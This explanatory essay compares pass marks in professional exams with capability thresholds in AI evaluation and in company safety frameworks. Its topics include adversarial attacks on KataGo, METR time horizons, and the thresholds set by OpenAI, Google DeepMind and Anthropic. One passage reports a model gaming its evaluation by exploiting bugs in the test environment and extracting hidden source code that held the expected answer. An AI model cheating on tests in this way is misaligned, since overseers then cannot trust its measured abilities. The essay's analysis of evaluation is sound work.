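The first adversary exploited a quirk in how games end by tricking KataGo into passing while behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained another adversary, which learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

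KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, but it still lost most of these games. At 4,096 positions per move, where the researchers estimate it is already much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97 per cent. At ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, it lost 72 per cent.

The adversary was weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games, learned its strategy and used it to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

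No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A player who wins 97 per cent of games against KataGo should be about 600 points above it, and therefore far above every human, but the adversary that did this lost to amateurs. A rating sums up how a player does against the opponents in its pool, who in Go are nearly all trying to play well. An attacker looks for the kind of position a system handles worst, and a high average is little guide to how badly the system will play there. If a company uses a "superhuman" program to catch intruders or to check another AI system's work, the program's worst performance may matter more than its rating.

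Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The adversary also needed many games against its target, and without further training it won only 6.1 per cent and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other Go programs. People have been much more successful at using the same trick against other programs, and have beaten several of the top ones with it.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then almost never won until the researchers trained it further against the improved networks.

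| KataGo network | Adversary | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Before the fix | Original | 10 million | 72% of 50 games |
| After the fix (May 2023) | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| After the fix (May 2023) | Trained further | 4,096 | 47% of 400 games |
| After the fix (May 2023) | Trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% of 40 games |

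The fix made KataGo harder to attack, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make an attack impractical. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, including repeated rounds of training against new adversaries and a different network design. Newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

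## How examiners justify a pass mark

A board that licenses doctors or electricians bars people who fail its exam from working, so it needs a reason to pass a candidate at 60 per cent and fail one at 59. A chess federation needs less justification for setting a title at 2500, because a player rated 2490 can keep playing. Specialists in psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, call the task of choosing a pass mark standard setting, and they have argued since at least the 1950s about what counts as a good reason for one.

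### The barely competent candidate

The best-known method comes from William Angoff, an American testing specialist, who described it in 1971. A panel of judges, usually people who do the job or teach it, first agrees on what someone who only just deserves to pass can and can't do. Each judge then goes through the exam and estimates, question by question, the probability that this imaginary candidate would answer correctly. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out, the pass mark *C* is the sum of the judges' average estimates:

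*C* = *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*n*</sub>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the average for the first question and *n* is the number of questions. Suppose three judges rate a five-question exam for electricians.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
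| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 3.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 |

The pass mark is 3 out of 5, the average score the judges would expect from barely competent electricians. If the board replaces question 5 with one as easy as question 1, the pass mark rises to 3.6, so an easier paper doesn't make it easier to pass.

A flat percentage pass mark doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the questions. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) compares two reading-test questions that measure the same narrow skill. When children had to pick out the word "firm" from three similar words, 56 per cent of second-graders got it right. When the word was "girl", 88 per cent did. A rule that pupils must get eight out of ten right would be severe with questions like the first and lenient with questions like the second.

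The table also shows the weak point of Angoff's method, which is that the pass mark depends on who the judges are. Judge A alone would have set it at 70 per cent and Judge C at 50. If the three judges were a random draw from all qualified judges, the standard error of their average would be about six percentage points, so a different panel could easily have chosen 55 or 65.

Two other methods rely less on the judges' imaginations. In the bookmark method, the board uses real candidates' results to list the questions from easiest to hardest. Each judge marks the place where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly drops below a set level, often two-thirds. In the contrasting-groups method, people who know the candidates' work sort them into competent and not yet competent, and the board looks for the score that best separates the two groups. The groups' scores nearly always overlap,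 so the board has to decide whether it is worse to pass someone who isn't yet competent or fail someone who is. The people doing the sorting also need a standard of competence before they start.

### How far judges disagree

Boards rarely accept a panel's first estimates. The judges usually compare them, discuss the widest gaps and estimate again. In a 1990 experiment described in *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, judges agreed most after getting feedback on their initial ratings.

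Discussion can move a pass mark a long way. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* follows a panel for the Korean medical licensing exam through five rounds of a simplified Angoff procedure, in which judges answer only yes or no for each question. The pass mark fell from 67.8 to 61.9 per cent (217 to 198 points out of 320), and the judges' answers moved closer together. The study also tried the Hofstee method, in which panellists name the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, and the board uses the actual scores to find a compromise. That gave a pass mark of 63.8 per cent, compared with the traditional 60. The judges' growing agreement is somewhat reassuring, but a panel can also converge because its members defer to one another.

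Different methods can produce much larger gaps. In 1976 Barbara Andrews and James Hecht had the same eight judges set a standard for a 180-question professional exam using two methods. In the Ebel method, judges sort questions by difficulty and relevance, then decide what share of each type a barely qualified person should get right. In the Nedelsky method, they cross out the wrong answers that the weakest passing student would recognise as wrong and assume the student guesses among the rest. The Ebel pass mark was 69 per cent and the Nedelsky pass mark was 46 per cent. Glass estimated the effect on candidates by assuming that scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 90 correct answers and a standard deviation of 22.5. On that assumption, 7 per cent of candidates would pass under the Ebel standard and 63 per cent under the Nedelsky standard. The curve is his guess, but any plausible one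 would give a huge difference.

Later comparisons have been less dramatic, and some found no difference between Angoff and contrasting groups. But according to *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, most of the literature shows that different methods yield different pass marks. Robert Brennan, a measurement specialist quoted there, saw little reason to expect them to agree, and others point out that the methods give judges different tasks. *Standard setting anchor statements* (Burr, Martin and colleagues, 2021) proposes another task, in which judges rate how important it is to know the answer, because a question that weak candidates often get wrong may still be one that no doctor should get wrong. Data on candidates would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what a pass ought to mean.

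### Is every pass mark arbitrary?

Glass thought there was a more basic problem than unreliable judges. He examined six families of methods for setting a pass mark and concluded that each was either openly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. He published the argument in a journal in 1978, which started the field's best-known controversy.

Glass mainly criticized the idea of minimal competence. He compared it to the "minimal lethal dose" that toxicologists once looked for, a dose just large enough to kill all or most animals of a species when a slightly smaller one would kill none. J. W. Trevan pointed out in 1927 that no such dose exists, because animals differ and deaths rise gradually as the dose increases. Glass argued that skills have no such threshold either, because some people will be successful parents below any minimum reading level, and some secretaries will do fine below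 any minimum typing speed. He also doubted that the roads would become less safe if driving examiners doubled the number of errors they allow on the written test.

He would have been persuaded by one kind of evidence, that people's later success rose with their test scores up to some point and then levelled off. That point would be a natural place to stop teaching. He expected such points to be rare. In the one experiment he knew of, James Block taught algebra to 91 pupils until they reached different levels of mastery. The group taught to 95 per cent did best on later tests, but the group taught to 85 per cent had the best attitude to algebra. Choosing a single pass mark from these results would mean deciding how to weigh pupils' attitudes against their test results.

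James Popham and Ronald Hambleton replied that standards are arbitrary only in the sense that people set them by judgement, which need not be capricious. A panel can choose qualified judges, describe the borderline candidate, look at the questions and record its reasons, which others can then criticise. *Cut scores and democracy* describes a different defence by Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven, who both argued that cut scores are justified by their use in improving education. This is a reason for having some cut score, but not for choosing 60 over 65.

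The dispute led more specialists to stop treating the pass mark as an unknown quantity that a good enough method could estimate, as *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) recounts. Lorrie Shepard conceded much of Glass's case when she wrote in 1984 that the standard is "a psychological construct in the judges' minds".

Glass proposed giving up absolute standards and asking only whether performance is getting better or worse. He had seen a sudden change go wrong in 1975, when a Florida school district replaced its definition of intellectual disability, an IQ below 75, with stricter criteria. So many pupils moved into ordinary classes, whose teachers had no training or materials for them, that the district went back to the old definition within about a month. Glass would have moved the cutoff slightly and watched what happened. This is good advice for a school system, but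 a medical board still has to pass or fail each candidate, and Glass admitted that judging by change leaves open how much change is enough.

### What a defence has to show

In 1994 Michael Kane, another measurement specialist, gave an influential account of how to defend a pass mark while accepting that it is a choice. He separated the passing score, a number on a test, from the performance standard, a description of how well someone must perform for a given purpose. A board has to show that the description suits the purpose and that the number matches the description. For an electrician, the description might be "can wire a house safely without supervision". If the passing score were 60, the board would need reasons to think that people who score 60 can do this and people who score well below 60 can't.

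Kane looked for three kinds of evidence to support a pass mark. Procedural evidence includes whether the judges were qualified and understood their task. Internal evidence includes whether the judges were consistent and whether another panel would have reached a similar number. External evidence includes results from another method or test, and what happens to candidates later. External evidence matters most for safety, because a careful and unanimous panel can still be wrong about who will do harm.

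Evidence that links exam scores to patient outcomes is the hardest kind to get. In 2014 John Norcini and colleagues compared the licensing scores of foreign-trained doctors in Pennsylvania with deaths among their heart patients. Each extra point on one exam went with about 0.2 per cent fewer deaths, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. This is good evidence that the exam measures something important. But all the doctors had passed, so the study can't show whether care changes sharply at the pass mark.

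### The error around a line

Even a well-justified pass mark will misjudge some people close to it, because the same person would score differently on another day or on another version of the test. Measurement error is the spread of those scores. Examiners estimate it with the formula

measurement error = *SD* × √(1 − reliability)

where *SD* is the standard deviation of scores across all test-takers, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.97, the error is 15 × √0.03, or 2.6 points. Roughly 95 per cent of a person's scores would fall within twice that distance of their average, so a recorded score of 71 is compatible with anything from 66 to 76.

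The margin of error matters a great deal at an IQ of 70, which clinicians have long used as an approximate upper limit for intellectual disability. The limit is norm-referenced: it is two standard deviations below the mean of 100, and on a bell curve about 2.3 per cent of people fall below it. About 4.8 per cent fall below 75, so raising the limit by the five-point margin of error would roughly double the number of people below it.

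In the United States a death sentence can depend on that margin. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities, but it left the definition largely to the states. Florida refused to consider other evidence of disability unless a prisoner had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall, sentenced to death there for a 1978 murder, had taken nine IQ tests over 40 years, scoring between 60 and 80. The state court excluded the two scores below 70, so the lowest that counted was 71.

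In *Hall v. Florida* (2014) the Supreme Court rejected this rule 5–4. It held that an IQ score represents a range, and that a prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be allowed to present other evidence, such as how he copes with daily life. The dissenting judges objected that Florida already dealt with error by letting prisoners take several tests. Averaging reduces error if the errors are independent, since the average of four scores has half the error of one. The majority answered that a flawed test, or an examiner who repeats the same mistake, can give consistently wrong results. In 2016 Florida's supreme court found that Hall was intellectually disabled and reduced his sentence to life in prison.

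The court required a closer look at anyone whose score was too close to the line for the test to classify them. It could have moved the line to 75 instead, but scores near that line would have been just as uncertain. A safety rule for AI could likewise require a closer look at any model whose score is within the margin of error of its cutoff.

### Even odds as a measure of ability

To compare candidates who have taken different questions, examiners use item response theory, which puts people and questions on one scale. In its simplest version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

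*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the person's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. This is the curve behind Elo ratings, with a question in place of the opponent. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 0.5, so a person's ability is the difficulty of the questions they get right half the time.

Setting the threshold at a 50% success rate is a convention that suits measurement, because results are most informative when success and failure are equally likely. Trevan had made a similar choice in toxicology when he replaced the minimal lethal dose with the dose that kills half the animals. Experimenters can measure that dose well, but it is not a safe dose.

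METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses the same convention for its "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes a typical time from the attempts that succeed. It then has a model try each task several times and fits the curve

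ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, *α* reflects the model's ability and *β* shows how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the value of *t* at which *P* is 0.5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80 per cent horizon. Neither figure measures how long a model can work on its own.

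The choice between 50 and 80 per cent makes a large difference to the measured horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's first estimates were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 per cent and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80. Those two points imply a *β* of about 0.37, and extending the curve to 99 per cent would give a horizon of about nine seconds. METR says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure such high reliability, so the nine-second figure is not a serious estimate. But it does show that a 14-hour horizon at 50 per cent is a poor guide to how a model would do on work where mistakes do serious harm.

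For misuse, a 50 per cent success rate may be too strict a requirement if an attacker can try again. How much retrying helps depends on whether a model's failures are random. METR put GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could keep trying and recognise a correct result would therefore complete about two-thirds of these tasks.

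Equal increases in task length do not bring equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI systems would have reached a 30-minute cutoff soon after a three-minute one, with little extra ability.

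The newest models are nearly beyond what METR's tasks can measure. METR warns that these tasks can't give reliable horizons above 16 hours, a notice it added in May 2026, on the day it published a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Even below that level the uncertainty is large. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the revised figure for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cutoffs at eight hours (a working day) and 40 hours (a working week) would both fall inside that interval.

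That interval leaves out some of the error. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between individuals, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better for measuring how fast models improve than for determining whether a model's horizon has passed a particular number of hours. Glass held a similar view of school tests.

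Models can also cheat. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on its standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such capabilities were getting harder to measure.

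### What AI testing has borrowed

AI testers have adopted much of the examiners' statistics but much less of their practice of justifying pass marks. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) notes that benchmark designers mainly want to rank models, and that validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to) is not their primary concern. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish results for each question, so that others can check whether a benchmark's scores reflect one ability or also formatting quirks and answers seen in training.

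Testers sometimes borrow a cutoff from another field. When one AI model grades another's work, they often check its agreement with other graders using a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Under a common rule, a kappa above 0.61 counts as "substantial" agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that the rule was made for human raters in behavioural research and has no special authority for AI graders. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who devised the rule, called its divisions "clearly arbitrary" in 1977.

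A description of a borderline case would be more useful to borrow. Company frameworks describe the dangerous ability, but an Angoff panel would need a description of a model that only just has it, including the kinds of question that model would still get wrong. The judges would find this difficult because nobody has worked with a model known to be barely dangerous, whereas examiners have taught hundreds of weak students. Models' strengths are also so uneven that experience with people is a poor guide. The contrasting-groups method has the same problem, since it needs a group of models already known to be dangerous.

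Even so, a panel could publish its estimates. The Korean researchers released their panellists' raw answers, so anyone can see how much the panellists disagreed and recalculate the pass mark. If a developer did this for a test of biological knowledge, outside specialists could challenge individual estimates, which they can't do when a developer publishes only the final number.

People have begun to check test results against real outcomes, at least for useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80 per cent horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their companies. For comparable models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because the extrapolated horizons are estimates based on scores on a general capability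 index. But a gap in that direction is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, and METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

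## How AI companies define "high" and "critical" capability

AI companies set their closest equivalents to a pass mark in safety frameworks, policies that state what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Most of these thresholds describe an ability in words and don't specify a score. Three of the most important frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The companies keep revising them. When Anterola and colleagues published their comparison in July 2026, it omitted a lower threshold that Google DeepMind had already added and quoted one that Anthropic had already rewritten. OpenAI's framework is older, but the company was still using its definitions in August 2026.

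"High" and "critical" don't mean the same thing at every company. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for both, and also during development for Critical models. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels", but Anterola and colleagues judge that its level for cyberattacks describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High. Anthropic names its thresholds after the threat, and its staff call the two for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

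| Threshold | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
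| Google DeepMind, tracked | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None |
| Google DeepMind, critical | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them | None |
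| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons | None |

(Google DeepMind's levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three companies have separate thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.)

OpenAI defines its levels by what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind defines its levels by what would happen as a result. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High without reaching Google DeepMind's level. For example, a model might automate attacks but add little harm if defenders fixed flaws as fast as it found them. Outcomes are closer to what people care about, but they are much harder to test before release.

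The companies have also reached different conclusions about their models. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High that August. Google DeepMind concluded in November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. The models, tests and definitions all differed, so nobody can tell from these conclusions which model was the most dangerous.

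### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 acknowledged, in an entry on cyberattacks, that a model able to automate sophisticated attacks could pose serious risks, but it left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. The next version, in February 2026, dropped the entry without settling either. Anthropic still tests its models for hacking ability, but the policy doesn't commit it to act on any result.

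In April 2026, testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme to give trusted users wider access. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, yet it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no equivalent threshold. Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but none of its own rules required it to.

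### Why the lines are where they are

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. Unlike a round percentile, this threshold is tied to a danger. But outsiders can't check the derivation, because the biological threshold refers to "reference scenarios" that the framework doesn't describe.

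Companies also define capability levels by whom the model would help. For biology, OpenAI's High level concerns help for novices, and its Critical level partly concerns help for experts. Anthropic's CB-1 concerns help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 now concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who have the necessary expertise. Science graduates vastly outnumber top weapons specialists, so a model that makes graduates dangerous adds far more potential attackers. The choice of group also determines whom testers should recruit.

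To judge how much a model helps someone, companies need a baseline, and they have chosen different ones. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example of a baseline for CB-2 is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

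These dates matter because a moving baseline can hide a growing danger. In an invented example, novices succeed at some dangerous task 2 per cent of the time with 2021 tools, 9 per cent with last year's model and 10 per cent with this year's. The new model's uplift is eight percentage points against the 2021 baseline but only one point against last year's model. If every company measured only the latest increase, novices' success rate could rise a lot over several years without any model crossing a threshold. A fixed baseline, however, counts help that people could already get elsewhere as part of the new model's uplift.

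Developers consider other companies' conduct at a later stage, when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind looks at the abilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available with weaker safeguards. OpenAI also takes this "marginal risk" into account. The reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every company relies on it, the one with the weakest safeguards can lower the standard for all of them without any change to the thresholds.

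### When a company cannot rule it out

Developers can't run a real attack to find out whether a model makes one possible, so they often have to decide without proof. They have increasingly taken precautions when they could not show that a model fell short of a threshold. Anthropic (2025) released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it couldn't rule out that the model gave the kind of help that required them. Under its policy at the time, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

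OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution, though it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice create a biological threat to the degree its definition required. By December 2025, it was also planning as though each new model could reach High for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players hack into practice systems to find hidden text, had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

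Precautionary classification lowers the cutoff in practice. The written threshold might be the ability to help a novice build a weapon, but the safeguards start once tests can no longer rule out that ability. A company that applies the rule honestly should therefore have to add safeguards sooner if its tests are poor than if they are good.

The simulated network attack shows how hard it can be to rule something out. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts. If its true chance of success had been 26 per cent, it would still have failed ten times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.74<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05. Ten failures therefore can't exclude a success rate as high as one in four with the usual 95 per cent confidence. Anterola and colleagues list the rate as below 5 per cent, but a tester would need 59 failures in a row to establish that from completed attacks alone. (The model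 got through 16 of the 32 steps on average, which is further evidence but doesn't translate directly into a success rate.)

As a precaution, Anthropic had earlier declined to rule out CB-1, but it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached this threshold. The exact verdict matters less once the safeguards are standard. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a system card is the report a company publishes on a model's tests), Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less detail if it already has the safeguards that crossing it would require.

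Caution disrupts a company's work more at the higher thresholds. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and experts' assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

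Anthropic has handled doubt about its higher threshold differently. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as before. Being unable to rule something out differs in degree from being somewhat uncertain, but neither company has published how likely it must be that a model has reached the threshold before stronger safeguards apply. Two companies that both consider themselves cautious could therefore make different decisions from the same evidence.

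### Where the numbers are

Numbers mostly appear in the tests that inform these judgements. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic set "benchmarks of notable capability", scores that deserve attention but don't by themselves mean the model has crossed a threshold.

| Test | Notable if the model | Opus 4.8's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring and designing a virus | Scores above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.89 |
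| Virology questions with images | Matches the experts' average of 0.221 | 0.470 |
| Designing DNA that gets past screening by gene-synthesis companies | Succeeds for all ten pathogens with at least one screening method | Succeeded for seven |
| Designing RNA sequences | Beats the 75th percentile of human participants | Fell short |
| Predicting how RNA sequences will perform | Beats the 75th percentile of human participants | Beat the 90th percentile |

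These cutoffs have very different bases. The 0.80 line is criterion-referenced, and Anthropic gives no reason in the card for choosing it over 0.75, which would have put Opus 4.8 above the line on both tasks. The virology line depends on how well a group of experts did. The RNA lines depend on the scores of 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning and biology, a much stronger comparison group than biology graduates in general. Anthropic also set a higher RNA line at the best participant's score, which is more sensitive to who happened to take part.

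Opus 4.8 scored more than twice the experts' average on the virology questions, but this had no separate consequence because Anthropic already had safeguards for CB-1. For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on a comparison with Mythos Preview, which it had judged to be below that threshold. Because it considered Opus 4.8 weaker overall, it ran only automated tests and skipped trials with people. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the biological and chemical evaluations, and that Anthropic had since rewritten the threshold. These points weaken the case for skipping the more expensive trials, because a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at the step that matters, but they don't show that Opus 4.8 was above the threshold.

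Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels so that a model can't reach a critical level unnoticed between assessments. These thresholds may combine test scores with experts' opinions, but the company's framework gives no figures. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google DeepMind still considers it far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold. That is reasonable if the test turned out to be too easy, but outsiders can't tell whether the company moved the threshold for that reason or for convenience unless it publishes the old and new thresholds and explains the change.

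Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. This measures how reliably the model refuses, not what it can do. People can also ask repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. But anyone with access to the queries could check whether xAI had met its condition, which they couldn't do with a threshold of "meaningful" or "significant" help.

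Anterola and colleagues propose a numerical minimum threshold for cyberattack capability that all companies could share. Stronger safeguards would apply once a model completed the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with each attempt limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). They fix the limit because models get further with more tokens. They chose zero because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and because a threshold of any success is easier to defend than one of, say, 5 per cent.

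The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to stop one lucky attempt from triggering it. But the specified type of interval has a lower end above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. With one success in ten attempts, it runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent, so one lucky attempt would still trigger the rule. A slightly higher bar, such as a lower end above 1 per cent, would fix this, but the choice of number would again need to be justified.

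### Anthropic rewrites its own line

Vague wording made two of Anthropic's thresholds hard to apply in April 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic admitted that for CB-1 "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". CB-2 then referred to models that could "significantly help" threat actors create weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic wrote that on "a very literal reading", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people doing such work, but that this reading did not match the dangers its policy was meant to address. It concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold and said it would probably change the wording.

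Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May. A model now meets it only if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic says the change clarifies what it had always meant, and believes its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold would still hold.

The revision made one part of the threshold harder to meet and another part easier. Replacing a specialist is much harder than giving significant help, so fewer models will meet that part of the definition. But the weapons now need only have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas previously the consequences had to be far worse. The new wording is better for testers because it specifies the team, the expertise and the comparison with 2023. It is also convenient for Anthropic, whose models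 had arguably met the threshold under the old wording.

### Why the companies want flexible wording

Anthropic has argued since 2024 that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or set off false alarms. Its best tests changed so often that it found getting board approval beforehand impractical. It also abandoned a sixfold safety buffer, meant to trigger action before a model reached a threshold, because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how big the buffer should be. The current policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe, without specifying which tests will support it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

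Google DeepMind says the right safeguards for future models depend on the threats at the time, so it may choose them only when a model reaches a capability level. It also admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". But Google DeepMind (2025) also said it had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and it later added the tracked level to cover less severe harm.

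Competition gave Anthropic another reason for flexibility. In its earlier policy, the company had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic (2026), the announcement of the February rewrite, presents the new version as a response to shortcomings the company had found in the old one. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

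In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite, Anthropic's Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI judged that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but that the value of the change would depend on how Anthropic and its competitors behaved.

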